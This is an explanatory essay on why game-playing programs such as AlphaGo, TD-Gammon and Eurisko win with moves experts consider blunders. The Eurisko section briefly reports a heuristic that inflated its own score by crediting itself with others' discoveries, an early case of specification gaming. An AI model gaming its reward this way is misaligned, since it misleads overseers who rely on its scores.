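# Why game-playing machines find winning strategies that look absurd to human experts

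## What makes one strategy better than another

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. The move proved decisive. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

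Programs for chess, backgammon, poker and several video games have also won with play that strong human players took for blunders. Explaining these cases requires knowing something about how such programs choose their moves, and exactly what "better" means when players of different abilities face the same position.

### How a program learns to choose a move

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that determines what a player will do in every situation they could face. A value estimate is a program's estimate of the chance of winning or the average payoff from a given position. Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move.

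AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that extended AlphaGo's methods to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), combines all three. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) for the expected result. The probabilities serve as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The program then simulates many ways the game might continue. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, applies the network there, and uses the new estimate to correct the estimates for the positions that led to it. The program then plays the move it examined most often.

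The network learns its estimates through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. In chess the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win. The program practises through self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts, while AlphaZero started with only the rules. AlphaZero gets no extra reward for a move that a human expert would find sensible.

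In games with hidden information, such as poker, a good strategy often has to be unpredictable. The usual standard is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) gives a small example. Two players each put $0.50 into the pot. Player 1 holds either the best card or the worst, with equal probability, and player 2 always holds a middling one. Player 1 can bet up to $3, after which player 2 calls or folds. In equilibrium, player 1 always bets $3 with the best card and bets $3 with the worst card three times out of four.

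Betting three times the pot on a hopeless card is sound, though it looks reckless. When player 2 calls, they risk $3 to win $4 (the pot plus the bet). Player 1 makes three bets on the worst card for every four on the best, so in seven calls player 2 wins $4 three times, loses $3 four times, and breaks even. If player 1 bluffed more, player 2 would profit by always calling. If player 1 bluffed less, player 2 could safely fold every time, and the best card would earn less.

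Real players are rarely in equilibrium. A game's metagame is the mix of strategies that its players currently use and expect, and the strategy that wins most often in a particular metagame may differ from the equilibrium one.

### The best strategy for a given player

The best strategy is the one, among those a player can carry out, with the highest chance of winning given the rules, the scoring and the opponents. Write *F* for the set of strategies the player can carry out, and *V(s, o)* for the chance that strategy *s* wins against opponent *o* under the rules in force. If the player meets opponent *o₁* with probability *p₁*, opponent *o₂* with probability *p₂*, and so on, then

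*V(s) = p₁V(s, o₁) + p₂V(s, o₂) + …*

and the best strategy is the member of *F* with the largest *V(s)*. Where a game pays in points or money, average payoff takes the place of the chance of winning.

The restriction to *F* matters a good deal, and Russell and Subramanian worked it out for computers in general in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They call an agent "bounded-optimal" if it runs the program with the highest expected value among all the programs its machine can run. One of their examples is chess under tournament rules. A program can be written to find the theoretically best move in every position, but it would lose every serious game on time. They also prove that, with a known deadline, the best choice is the highest-quality decision procedure that finishes in time. If one procedure has quality 0.5 and takes five seconds, and another has quality 0.7 and takes seven, the first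 is optimal when the deadline is six seconds.

A change in the rules can turn a blunder into a good move. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess, including one in which pawns advance only one square at a time. In one game under that rule, Black moves a knight to the edge of the board. This would be a blunder in ordinary chess, because White could push a pawn two squares and attack both black knights at once. Under the altered rule the pawn cannot get there in one move, so the knight move is sound. In another version, pawns can also move sideways. There the Chigorin Defence, an opening considered slightly inferior in ordinary chess, lost every game in a small sample played at one minute per move.

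### Why a machine and an expert choose differently

A machine's choice can differ from an expert's for five reasons. The machine may estimate value more accurately, pursue a different objective, face different opponents, have different actions available, or be wrong. More than one of these can apply to the same move.

An experiment by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, comes close to isolating the value estimate. Participants chose ten moves through a network of links that added or subtracted points. The most valuable links, worth 400 points each, lay beyond early losses. In the human-only groups, one participant out of 600 discovered that taking those losses led to a higher total score. A learning program discovered this in less than five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. People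 in the first round of the experiment completed six networks in the same time. The people and the program had the same moves and scoring but valued early losses differently. However, the researchers designed the networks to mislead people who avoid losses, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often experts misjudge a game studied for centuries.

Differences in objective are easy to mistake for differences in skill. Most strong Go programs maximise the chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a program that is far ahead will give up points for safety. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that AI players made errors, counted by points lost, on about 21% of moves, more than four times the rate of human professionals. In positions where the game was still open, the AI rate fell to 2.1%, less than half the professionals' rate. Part of the gap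 also arose because professionals resign lost games, while programs play on and add desperate moves to the record.

AlphaZero produced a more extreme case in a version of chess that allows players to capture their own pieces. About 1% of its self-captures removed its own queen, mostly for no purpose, in positions it was already winning. Its reward did not depend on how quickly it won, so wasting the queen did not reduce that reward. Human experts also have their own objectives. Dharna and colleagues point out that experienced players often keep a safety margin because they want consistent results, while a program that maximises average reward will accept more disasters if that raises the average.

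The best move in a position can depend on the opponent. Fog of War chess is a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) discusses a position from this variant where one tactic wins immediately at least half the time and otherwise leaves the player well behind. The tactic is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but it may be a poor gamble against a much weaker one, because the player would probably win the slower endgame anyway.

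Odds chess, in which one side starts without a piece, is a stranger example. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, is the strongest engine at giving odds. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that when Leela starts without a queen, its results improve until it searches about 800 positions per move. Beyond that, it plays more like the best ordinary chess engines, which do worse at odds chess. The likely reason is that deeper search judges moves against better replies than a human opponent will find, and a player without a queen needs the opponent to make mistakes.

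Conventions that work in one group of players can also fail in another. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. A program trained on human games lost heavily against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human games.

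Finally, a move that looks absurd may be a mistake. The machine learns to estimate the value of positions in training, and its estimates can be badly off for positions that training seldom reached. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, notes that AI systems frequently settle for inferior strategies when these are easier to discover. Winning the game doesn't prove the move was good, since a player with other strengths can survive a bad one. Telling an error from a discovery usually takes deeper search, many repeated games, or opponents who try to punish the move.

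### Plan A and Plan B

The effect of feasible actions is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose Plan A wins 60% of games for anyone who tries it. Plan B depends on a hard manoeuvre, and wins 80% of games if the manoeuvre succeeds and 20% if it fails. For a player who succeeds with probability *p*, Plan B wins with probability

*0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p*

Plan B wins more often than Plan A, which wins 60% of games, only when the player's chance *p* of carrying it out is greater than two thirds. A human who succeeds 40% of the time wins 44% of games with Plan B and should stay with Plan A, so an expert who calls Plan B a blunder is giving human players sound advice. A machine that succeeds 95% of the time should use Plan B, because it wins 77% of games that way.

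Plan B may also not remain the machine's better choice. If opponents learn to defend, so that a successful manoeuvre wins 62% of games instead of 80%, the machine wins 59.9% of games with Plan B, and Plan A is again marginally better. A game designer can have the same effect by weakening the units involved, and designers generally tune unit strength to human skill.

Darts offers a parallel, because the best target for a professional can be the wrong one for a less accurate player. The triple 20 is the most valuable target on the board, and most players aim for it whatever their skill, as Tibshirani, Price and Taylor observe in *A Statistician Plays Darts*. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, calculated where a player should aim, assuming that throws scatter equally in all directions. The triple 20 is best until the standard deviation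 of the scatter reaches 1.6 cm, when the best target jumps to the triple 19, on the other side of the board. It then moves gradually towards the bullseye as accuracy declines. Across the kinds of scatter they modelled, a player who keeps aiming at the triple 20 can lose as much as 7.5 points per three darts.

The difference in accuracy can be much larger with machines. Scharre describes a simulated dogfight competition in which an AI pilot beat an experienced human 15–0, partly by firing while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Pilot training bans the shot because it risks a collision, and one fighter pilot called it "almost impossible" for humans. In a real-time video game such as StarCraft II, the hard manoeuvre may be controlling many units separately within a second or two.

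### Memory and teaching

Besides carrying out a strategy precisely enough, people have to remember it and usually have to learn it from someone else. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that much of human thinking is a response to limited time, computation and communication. People break problems into subgoals because a brain cannot plan all the way to the end, and they teach because they cannot copy experience from one brain to another. A program with enough computation can do without subgoals. Griffiths suggests that this is why some computer play seemed alien to Go experts, who looked for the goal behind a move when its only merit was a small expected advantage many steps later.

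His other example is the Rubik's Cube. *God's Number is 20*, by Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues, describes their 2010 proof that any of the cube's 43 quintillion positions can be solved in twenty turns or fewer. The calculation took about 35 years of computer time, spread over many machines. The methods that people can memorise typically need more than forty turns, and Griffiths puts the fastest human solvers at around fifty. Those solvers rely on fixed sequences of turns, called algorithms, for patterns they have learned to recognise. The dominant method in its full form requires about a hundred algorithms, according to Krakauer, Kardeş and Grochow (2025), in *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube*.

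For most positions, Rokicki and colleagues needed only a solution of twenty turns or fewer and did not look for the shortest, so their proof did not quite produce the gigantic lookup table of shortest solutions that Griffiths describes. A program doesn't need such a table, because by the team's figures a good desktop computer of the time could find the shortest solution to a random position in about three seconds.

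The longer human solution is still better for a person racing the clock, who can recognise a pattern and turn the cube at once. People can also find short solutions, but not at racing speed. Krakauer and colleagues report that in contests that count turns instead of seconds, the best competitors began to produce twenty-turn solutions around 2015.

In poker, rules simple enough to remember are less accurate. The strategy researchers computed for one two-player form of Texas hold 'em took up six terabytes. Ganzfried and Yusuf wanted rules a person could use, so they solved 100,000 small poker games and fitted decision trees (branching series of if-then questions) to a large sample of the solutions. Trees with more levels made smaller errors, but the number of questions grew exponentially with the number of levels.

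A good move can break a rule of thumb without showing that the rule is bad. Suppose a rule gives the right move in nine positions out of ten, and the exceptions share no feature that a person could learn to spot. A person does best by following the rule every time, but a program that evaluates each position separately can also find the right move in the exceptions.

But some machine strategies are simple enough for people to pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran 15 groups in which three programs played only in the first round, and people in later rounds learned by watching players from the round before. In nine of these groups, people in the final round still used the strategy of taking early losses. When asked to describe their approach, roughly 30% to 50% of participants in each round said they had accepted losses on purpose.

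## 1977 to 1995: endgame tables, a war-game fleet and backgammon openings

### Queen against rook

An odd-looking move is easiest to judge when someone has already worked out every possible continuation. In 1977 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had such a solution for a small part of chess, the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Chess players knew that the side with the queen should win, but not how hard the win was against the best defence.

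Thompson's table covers 1.9 million positions, by ChessBase's count, and he computed it backwards from the end of the game. The program starts with every position in which the rook's side is in checkmate. It then marks positions where the queen's side can reach one of these in a single move as wins in one. Next it marks positions as lost for the rook's side if that side is to move and every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for the queen. The program repeats the last two steps, moving further from checkmate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark.

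Write *D(p)* for the number of moves the queen's side needs to give mate from position *p*, and let *q* be any position that the player to move can reach from *p*. Then

*D(p) = 1 + the smallest D(q)*, if the queen's side is to move

*D(p) = the largest D(q)*, if the rook's side is to move

To play perfectly, each side then looks up its available moves in the table. The attacker moves to the position with the smallest number and the defender to the one with the largest. The table uses no training or value estimates, so if the calculation is correct, the table's defensive move holds out longest even when it looks wrong to a grandmaster.

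Grandmasters found the defence bewildering. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players at a tournament in New Jersey who said that winning with the queen was easy, then failed repeatedly against the table. One of them was Walter Browne, a United States champion. In 1978 Browne tried to beat the table's defence, played by Thompson's chess machine Belle, within 50 moves and failed, according to the newspaper columnist Rubery in *Mark Rubery Chess*. The limit comes from the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. It was generous, because with best play the side with the queen can mate or win the rook within 31 moves from any winning position. Browne prepared for a rematch and won the rook on the 50th move.

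The players had reason to be confident. Rubery points out that the endgame usually looks easy in tournaments because the defender doesn't know how to make it difficult. The experts had learned methods that worked against human defenders, but when they used them against a perfect defence, they ran through their moves without making progress. As in odds chess, though, the best move against perfect play is not always the hardest one for a person to meet.

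Larger tables produced stranger play. Thompson later found an ending with rook and knight against two knights that takes 262 moves to win with best play on both sides. For most of those moves, the pieces circle without any progress a human player would recognise.

### Eurisko's fleet

No one could compute an exact table for Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game that is part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won the United States national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 with fleets designed with his program Eurisko.

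In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat estimated that designing each ship required about 50 choices with roughly ten options apiece, which makes 10⁵⁰ possible designs. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. The game's designers had modeled the problem mathematically and concluded that the best fleet consisted of about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants brought something similar, and Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of this kind as its starting point.

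Lenat began by entering 146 concepts by hand, including armour, agility and the various weapons. Each had a score for how useful it was. Eurisko then went through a cycle of alteration and testing:

1. It changed the number of ships in a fleet, their size or their weapons, and discarded versions that broke the rules of the game.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
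3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several heuristics, or rules of thumb, each of which would favour the winning design.
4. It tested these heuristics against the records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one heuristic and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.
5. It used the surviving heuristics to guide the next round of changes.

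After dozens of simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, the guns' usefulness score fell from 500 to 100. In total, the program simulated about 10,000 battles over several weeks, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Changes to the fleet were random at first, but the heuristics soon led to more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. According to one of the most general heuristics, the right choice was almost always near an extreme but not at it.

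The resulting fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were slow, heavily armoured missile ships of a single type. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted by collins355, lists them at 11,100 tons and about 13 billion credits each. These ships carried dozens of small weapons and none of the huge guns that other players relied on. Most also had one laser, only to absorb damage, because the rules spread hits across a ship's weapons unrealistically.

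Other features exploited the rules even more directly. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Eurisko found its strangest ship by accident. In one simulation, the last survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could never hit it. Eurisko added a similar ship to its fleet. It also designed a slow, unarmoured ship with one easily aimed weapon. This ship was useless in an ordinary battle, and its only purpose was to destroy an opponent's lifeboat.

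Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleet because it had practically no large weapons. In the most common battle, about 20 conventional ships sank 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. The second exchange left 11 conventional ships against 70. After two more exchanges, 1 conventional ship faced 46, and the next exchange ended the battle.

Ship for ship, the conventional fleet was far more deadly. Each of its ships sank 0.75 enemies in the first exchange, against about 0.052 for each of Eurisko's. But numbers help a fleet in two ways, since a larger fleet fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy. Lanchester's square law, a standard model of combat, captures both effects by multiplying each ship's rate of kills by the square of the number of ships. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, gives this law as the reason the fleet won. With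 the figures from the first exchange, the two strengths are

*Conventional fleet: 0.75 × 20² = 300*

*Eurisko's fleet: 0.052 × 96² ≈ 480*

The model is only approximate here, but it correctly predicts the winner. It also shows how the fleet could look hopeless to anyone comparing one ship with another.

Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents gave up in the first or second round. The finalist had also built heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but he had no equivalent of the lifeboat. He surrendered after Lenat explained that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, it could leave the lifeboat in front, withdraw everything else for repairs and start the battle again, as often as necessary.

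His fleet is evidence that a person could arrive at much the same design, and so are draft rule changes from February 1982 preserved among Lenat's files. In the draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) reports that the first year's tournaments were won by "Rocks", ships with hulls made from asteroids, and not by the sleek battleships many people expected. The best weapon was the nuclear missile, which cost nothing, weighed nothing and never ran out. The giant guns were expensive and too easily put out of action. Housman also complained that designers were buying single weapons just to absorb hits, as Eurisko did with lasers. Some games had run past 400 turns without a result.

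The conventional fleet was therefore poorly suited to the game's rules. Lenat thought most designers had borrowed principles from real warfare, while Eurisko started with few assumptions. He acknowledged that its discoveries were mostly loopholes and had little to do with real naval design.

For 1982 the organisers banned repairs during battle, which made the lifeboat nearly worthless. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only about a week before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's specific designs were now illegal or useless, but its general heuristics still applied. Unlike the previous fleet, the new one consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour. Players jeered again, but Eurisko's fleet won a second time. By Lenat's account, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

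### How much of the win was Eurisko's

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and the program 40%. About every 12 hours of computer time, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He maintained that the program had produced all the innovative designs, and that neither he nor the program could have won alone. He did not test these impressions by running the program without his corrections.

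Eurisko did need supervision. In other work, one of its heuristics quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that the heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. This is an early example of specification gaming, scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. Lenat had to put part of the code where the heuristics could not change it.

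Traveller players have since raised doubts too. In the discussion that Pete started, one player objects that the 1981 fleet should never have qualified, because it relied on disposable fuel tanks to meet the requirement for long-distance travel. Another replies that the fleet complied with the rules as written, but suspects that the tanks were Lenat's idea and not the program's. The ban on repairs and Housman's proposals were clearly responses to the first year's results, but some rule changes would have come anyway, because the published game already set a higher level of technology for each year's tournament. The story that the organisers rewrote the rules to stop Eurisko therefore needs some qualification. Pete had the 1981 fleet list but could not find the one for 1982, which makes the second victory harder to examine.

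For decades nobody could check Eurisko, because Lenat said he had kept no copy. After his death in 2023, his old files at Stanford became public. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, White_Flame describes finding Eurisko and files related to Traveller among them. Another enthusiast got Eurisko running with almost no changes. That confirms the program was real and worked, but not how much credit for the fleet belongs to it and how much to Lenat. To test that, someone would have to repeat the fleet design without Lenat's daily corrections.

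### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, the machine's unusual choices exposed a mistake in expert opinion that had lasted for about 30 years. Two players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a point holding a single opposing checker sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent.

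The dice in backgammon make it impractical to search far ahead. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, or some 400 possibilities per turn. A strong program therefore has to judge positions well. Earlier programmers had tried to copy experts' judgement. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, instead had a neural network learn by playing against itself.

Tesauro's method, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), was temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction using the one that comes after it. The program uses a network to estimate the expected result of every position it could reach with the current roll, and plays the move with the best estimate. If it estimates a 50% chance of winning and then 60% after the next move, the first estimate was probably too low, so the program adjusts the network to raise it. At the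 end of the game, the program uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

The full rule also corrects estimates from further back. Let *Yₜ* be the estimate at step *t*, *w* the network's adjustable numbers (its weights), and *∇Yₜ* the direction in which changing the weights raises *Yₜ* fastest. The change in the weights is

*Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)*

Here *α* is a small number that keeps each adjustment modest, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. If *λ* is 0.7, the position one step back gets 70% of the weight and the one before it 49%. Only the final result is certain at first, so positions near the end of the game are the easiest to learn. Their improved estimates then help correct the estimates for the positions that lead to them.

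The network started by playing at random, so its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers, avoid exposing its own and build safe points. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the checkers was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from the games of experts. The full TD-Gammon also received some features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade. With these features it surpassed every previous backgammon program.

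The dice probably helped, because they forced the network into a wide variety of positions, including ones it would not have chosen. Tesauro warns that in a game without chance, a program playing itself might reach only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

### What the matches could show

In 1991 TD-Gammon lost a total of 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, including former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. An improved version lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. A third version played 40 games against Robertie and lost by a single point, after leading until the last game.

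Luck has a large influence over so few games. A normal win is worth one point and a "gammon", a win before the loser has removed any checkers from the board, is worth two. If about a quarter of games end in gammons, the standard deviation of the result is roughly √(0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 2²), or 1.3 points per game. Players can also double the stakes during a game, which increases the standard deviation further. Even without doubling, the margin of error on a 40-game average is about plus or minus 0.4 points per game, so Robertie might have been clearly better or clearly worse than the program. The 51-game loss, about a quarter of a point per game, also falls within the margin of error for two equal players.

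Analysis of individual moves is better evidence. A rollout tests a move by having a computer play the resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls, then averaging the results. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, used rollouts to check the difficult decisions in dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He concluded that TD-Gammon judged complicated positions far better than he did, although he still played some technical endings better.

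One of TD-Gammon's most surprising choices was in a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a move that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon played two of the fours the same way. Sylvester used the other two to build a blocking point, while the program used them to advance two checkers from deep in the opponent's territory, giving up what experts considered a better defensive position. In an extensive rollout, the program's move was worth almost a tenth of a point more than Sylvester's.

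### Why players kept slotting

TD-Gammon also played some opening rolls differently from the experts. With a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, nearly all experts used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, known as slotting, leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent misses it, the player has a good chance of covering it next turn and securing a valuable point. TD-Gammon instead chose to split the two checkers furthest from home by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Splitting did better than slotting in its rollouts.

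These rollouts could mislead, because TD-Gammon itself played out the positions. If it played badly after a slot, slotting would look worse than it was. Tesauro acknowledges this problem, but reports that experts had found even mediocre programs' rollouts reliable for most ordinary positions. He also explains how TD-Gammon could choose well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. The positions it had to choose between were very similar, so the errors were similar too and largely cancelled out.

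Slotting could survive for so long because small differences are almost invisible in ordinary play. To detect an edge of 0.01 points per game with 95% confidence, when the standard deviation is 1.3, a player needs about

*(1.96 × 1.3 / 0.01)² ≈ 65,000 games*

Playing 65,000 games at 20 a day would take nearly nine years, even if every game began with one of the three rolls in question. Only a fifth of games do, so collecting that many relevant games means playing about 325,000. Even that total assumes that the player already knows exactly how well the other move does. Measuring both moves from scratch takes about 130,000 games with each. Nearly everyone slotted at the time, so hardly anyone was recording what happened after a split.

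By the same formula, detecting an edge of 0.1 points, like the one in Sylvester's position, takes only about 650 games. A rollout of several thousand games can detect a difference of that size in a few hours of computing, but a difference of 0.01 points would need a much longer run.

Robertie published the rollout results in 1992. A few top players began to split and had some notable tournament successes, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. Those successes may have persuaded other players, but the rollouts were the real evidence, because a few tournaments contain far too few games to show which opening is better.

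## 2016 to 2018: Go and chess moves that broke expert rules

Go programs chose their moves using rollouts, which backgammon players had used after games to settle arguments about a move. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Programmers also had no reliable way to estimate who was ahead in the middle of a game.

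### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind built one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. It trained the first, the policy network, on 30 million positions from an online Go server to estimate how likely a human player was to choose each legal move (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). In positions the network had not seen before, its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time.

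The value network estimated who would win. To produce training examples, the team copied the policy network and improved the copy through self-play until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. The copy then played against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game. When the team had earlier trained the value network on every position from complete human games, it memorised the games and judged new positions poorly, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result.

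Tree search combined the two networks. For each move it considers, the search stores the policy network's probability *P*, the number of simulations *N* that have tried the move, and the average result *Q* of those simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the largest value of

*Q + c × P × √(total N) / (1 + N)*

*Total N* is the number of simulations through all the moves in that position, and *c* controls how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and with a rollout, in which a crude but very fast policy plays the game to the end. AlphaGo averages the two estimates and uses the result to update *Q* for every move along the way. When the search ends, AlphaGo, like AlphaZero, plays the move it examined most often.

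Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.3 and another a probability of 0.0001. At first the likely move's bonus is 3,000 times larger. If the two moves are equally good, the unlikely one does not catch up until the search has tried the likely one 2,999 times. If AlphaGo tries a move that people almost never play, it therefore does so late in the search, and it chooses that move only if the results are clearly better.

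The team found that AlphaGo played better when the move probabilities *P* came from the network that imitated people, although the self-trained copy was the stronger player. They attributed this to people choosing a wider variety of promising moves. Using the imitation network also gave AlphaGo an estimate of how likely a human was to play any move it considered.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of game two, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. This pushes the opponent towards the edge. The opponent gains territory there, and the attacker gains influence, meaning stones that will help in later fights nearby.

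AlphaGo played its shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, who was in Seoul, recalled in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from childhood to play this move only on the third or fourth line. A fifth-line shoulder hit lets the opponent build territory along the fourth line, which players considered too much to concede. Silver said some were so shocked that they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

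Marc Lanctot, another member of the team, wrote in the same collection that he was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the games to the room. When the move appeared, Baker paused, then tried to work out the reason for it aloud and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot says he did not realize how unusual the move was until he saw the public reaction, which included T-shirts and articles about the move.

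AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move, according to an account published by Google Arts & Culture. With 36 stones already on the board, a person choosing an empty point at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play there. The estimate is a prediction, not a count of what professionals had done in similar positions. The policy network in the 2016 paper was trained on games from a public server, most of them between amateurs.

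Move 37 was also part of a larger plan that ignored convention. In *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), published on the day of the game, Go software developer Anders Kierulf pointed out that AlphaGo had left the bottom of the board at move 13 without first making the extension that professionals would have played. At move 15 it threatened to cut between two of Lee's stones, which players normally do much later. The shoulder hit made these earlier moves work together, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory in the area.

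It is harder to say how much the move contributed to the win. Lee resigned when he was a few points behind. He said at the press conference that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). If he was right, AlphaGo was not losing before Move 37, so the move did not turn the game around.

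Later analysis supports the move itself. The website AI Sensei checked the game with KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one exchange of moves elsewhere and then played the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the rule against fifth-line shoulder hits had an exception that people had missed, although KataGo uses similar methods to AlphaGo and could share some of its errors.

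### Winning by half a point

Other odd moves came from AlphaGo's objective. In training it received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the score. Consider a position with two candidate moves. The first wins 90% of the time, by 1.5 points on average. The second wins 80% of the time, by 15 points on average. The expected rewards are

*First move: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8*

*Second move: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6*

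Suppose one move wins by 1.5 points 90% of the time and another wins by 15 points 80% of the time. AlphaGo should play the first, because its objective is to maximize its chance of winning, whatever the margin. If defeats after either move are by 10 points on average, the first move has an average margin of 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.35 points and the second 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. Someone counting territory would conclude that AlphaGo had given up almost ten points.

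In principle, human players also want only to win, by any margin, but they cannot estimate their chance of winning to within a few per cent, so they count points instead. A large lead also protects them against their own later mistakes. A player who often loses five points in the endgame is right to want a lead of more than five, while a program that rarely does so can safely trade those points for a simpler position.

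In game five, one move looked very different by the two measures. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, used the program's records to write a commentary, *Challenge Match*. He describes a fight on the left side in which AlphaGo seemed about to rescue a group of stones. At move 58, it instead played an exchange that let the whole group die. Fan wondered at first whether AlphaGo had blundered, as it had in game four, which Lee won. But in the records, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed.

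The dead stones made possible a strong move at the bottom of the board that would have failed earlier, and AlphaGo gained a large area there. Its estimated chance of winning was 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68 and 92% at move 144. The expected margin at that point was small, but Fan considered AlphaGo's endgame calculations reliable. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

Fan did not think the sacrifice was the best move. He called it foolish from a human point of view and said AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game sooner. The steady estimate doesn't show that it was the best move either, because AlphaGo produced both the estimate and the move. If it misjudged the fight, the same mistake would have made the estimate look steady. The safest conclusion is that losing the stones weakened AlphaGo's position far less than a count of territory suggested.

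A narrow win is weak evidence that two players are close in strength. AlphaGo won by 2.5 points in the only game of its match against Fan Hui that did not end in resignation. A program that is not designed to maximize its margin may win by half a point when it could have won by twenty.

### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so it started with human habits and departed from some of them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and trained on no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its single network in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network both proposes moves and estimates the result, with no rollouts.

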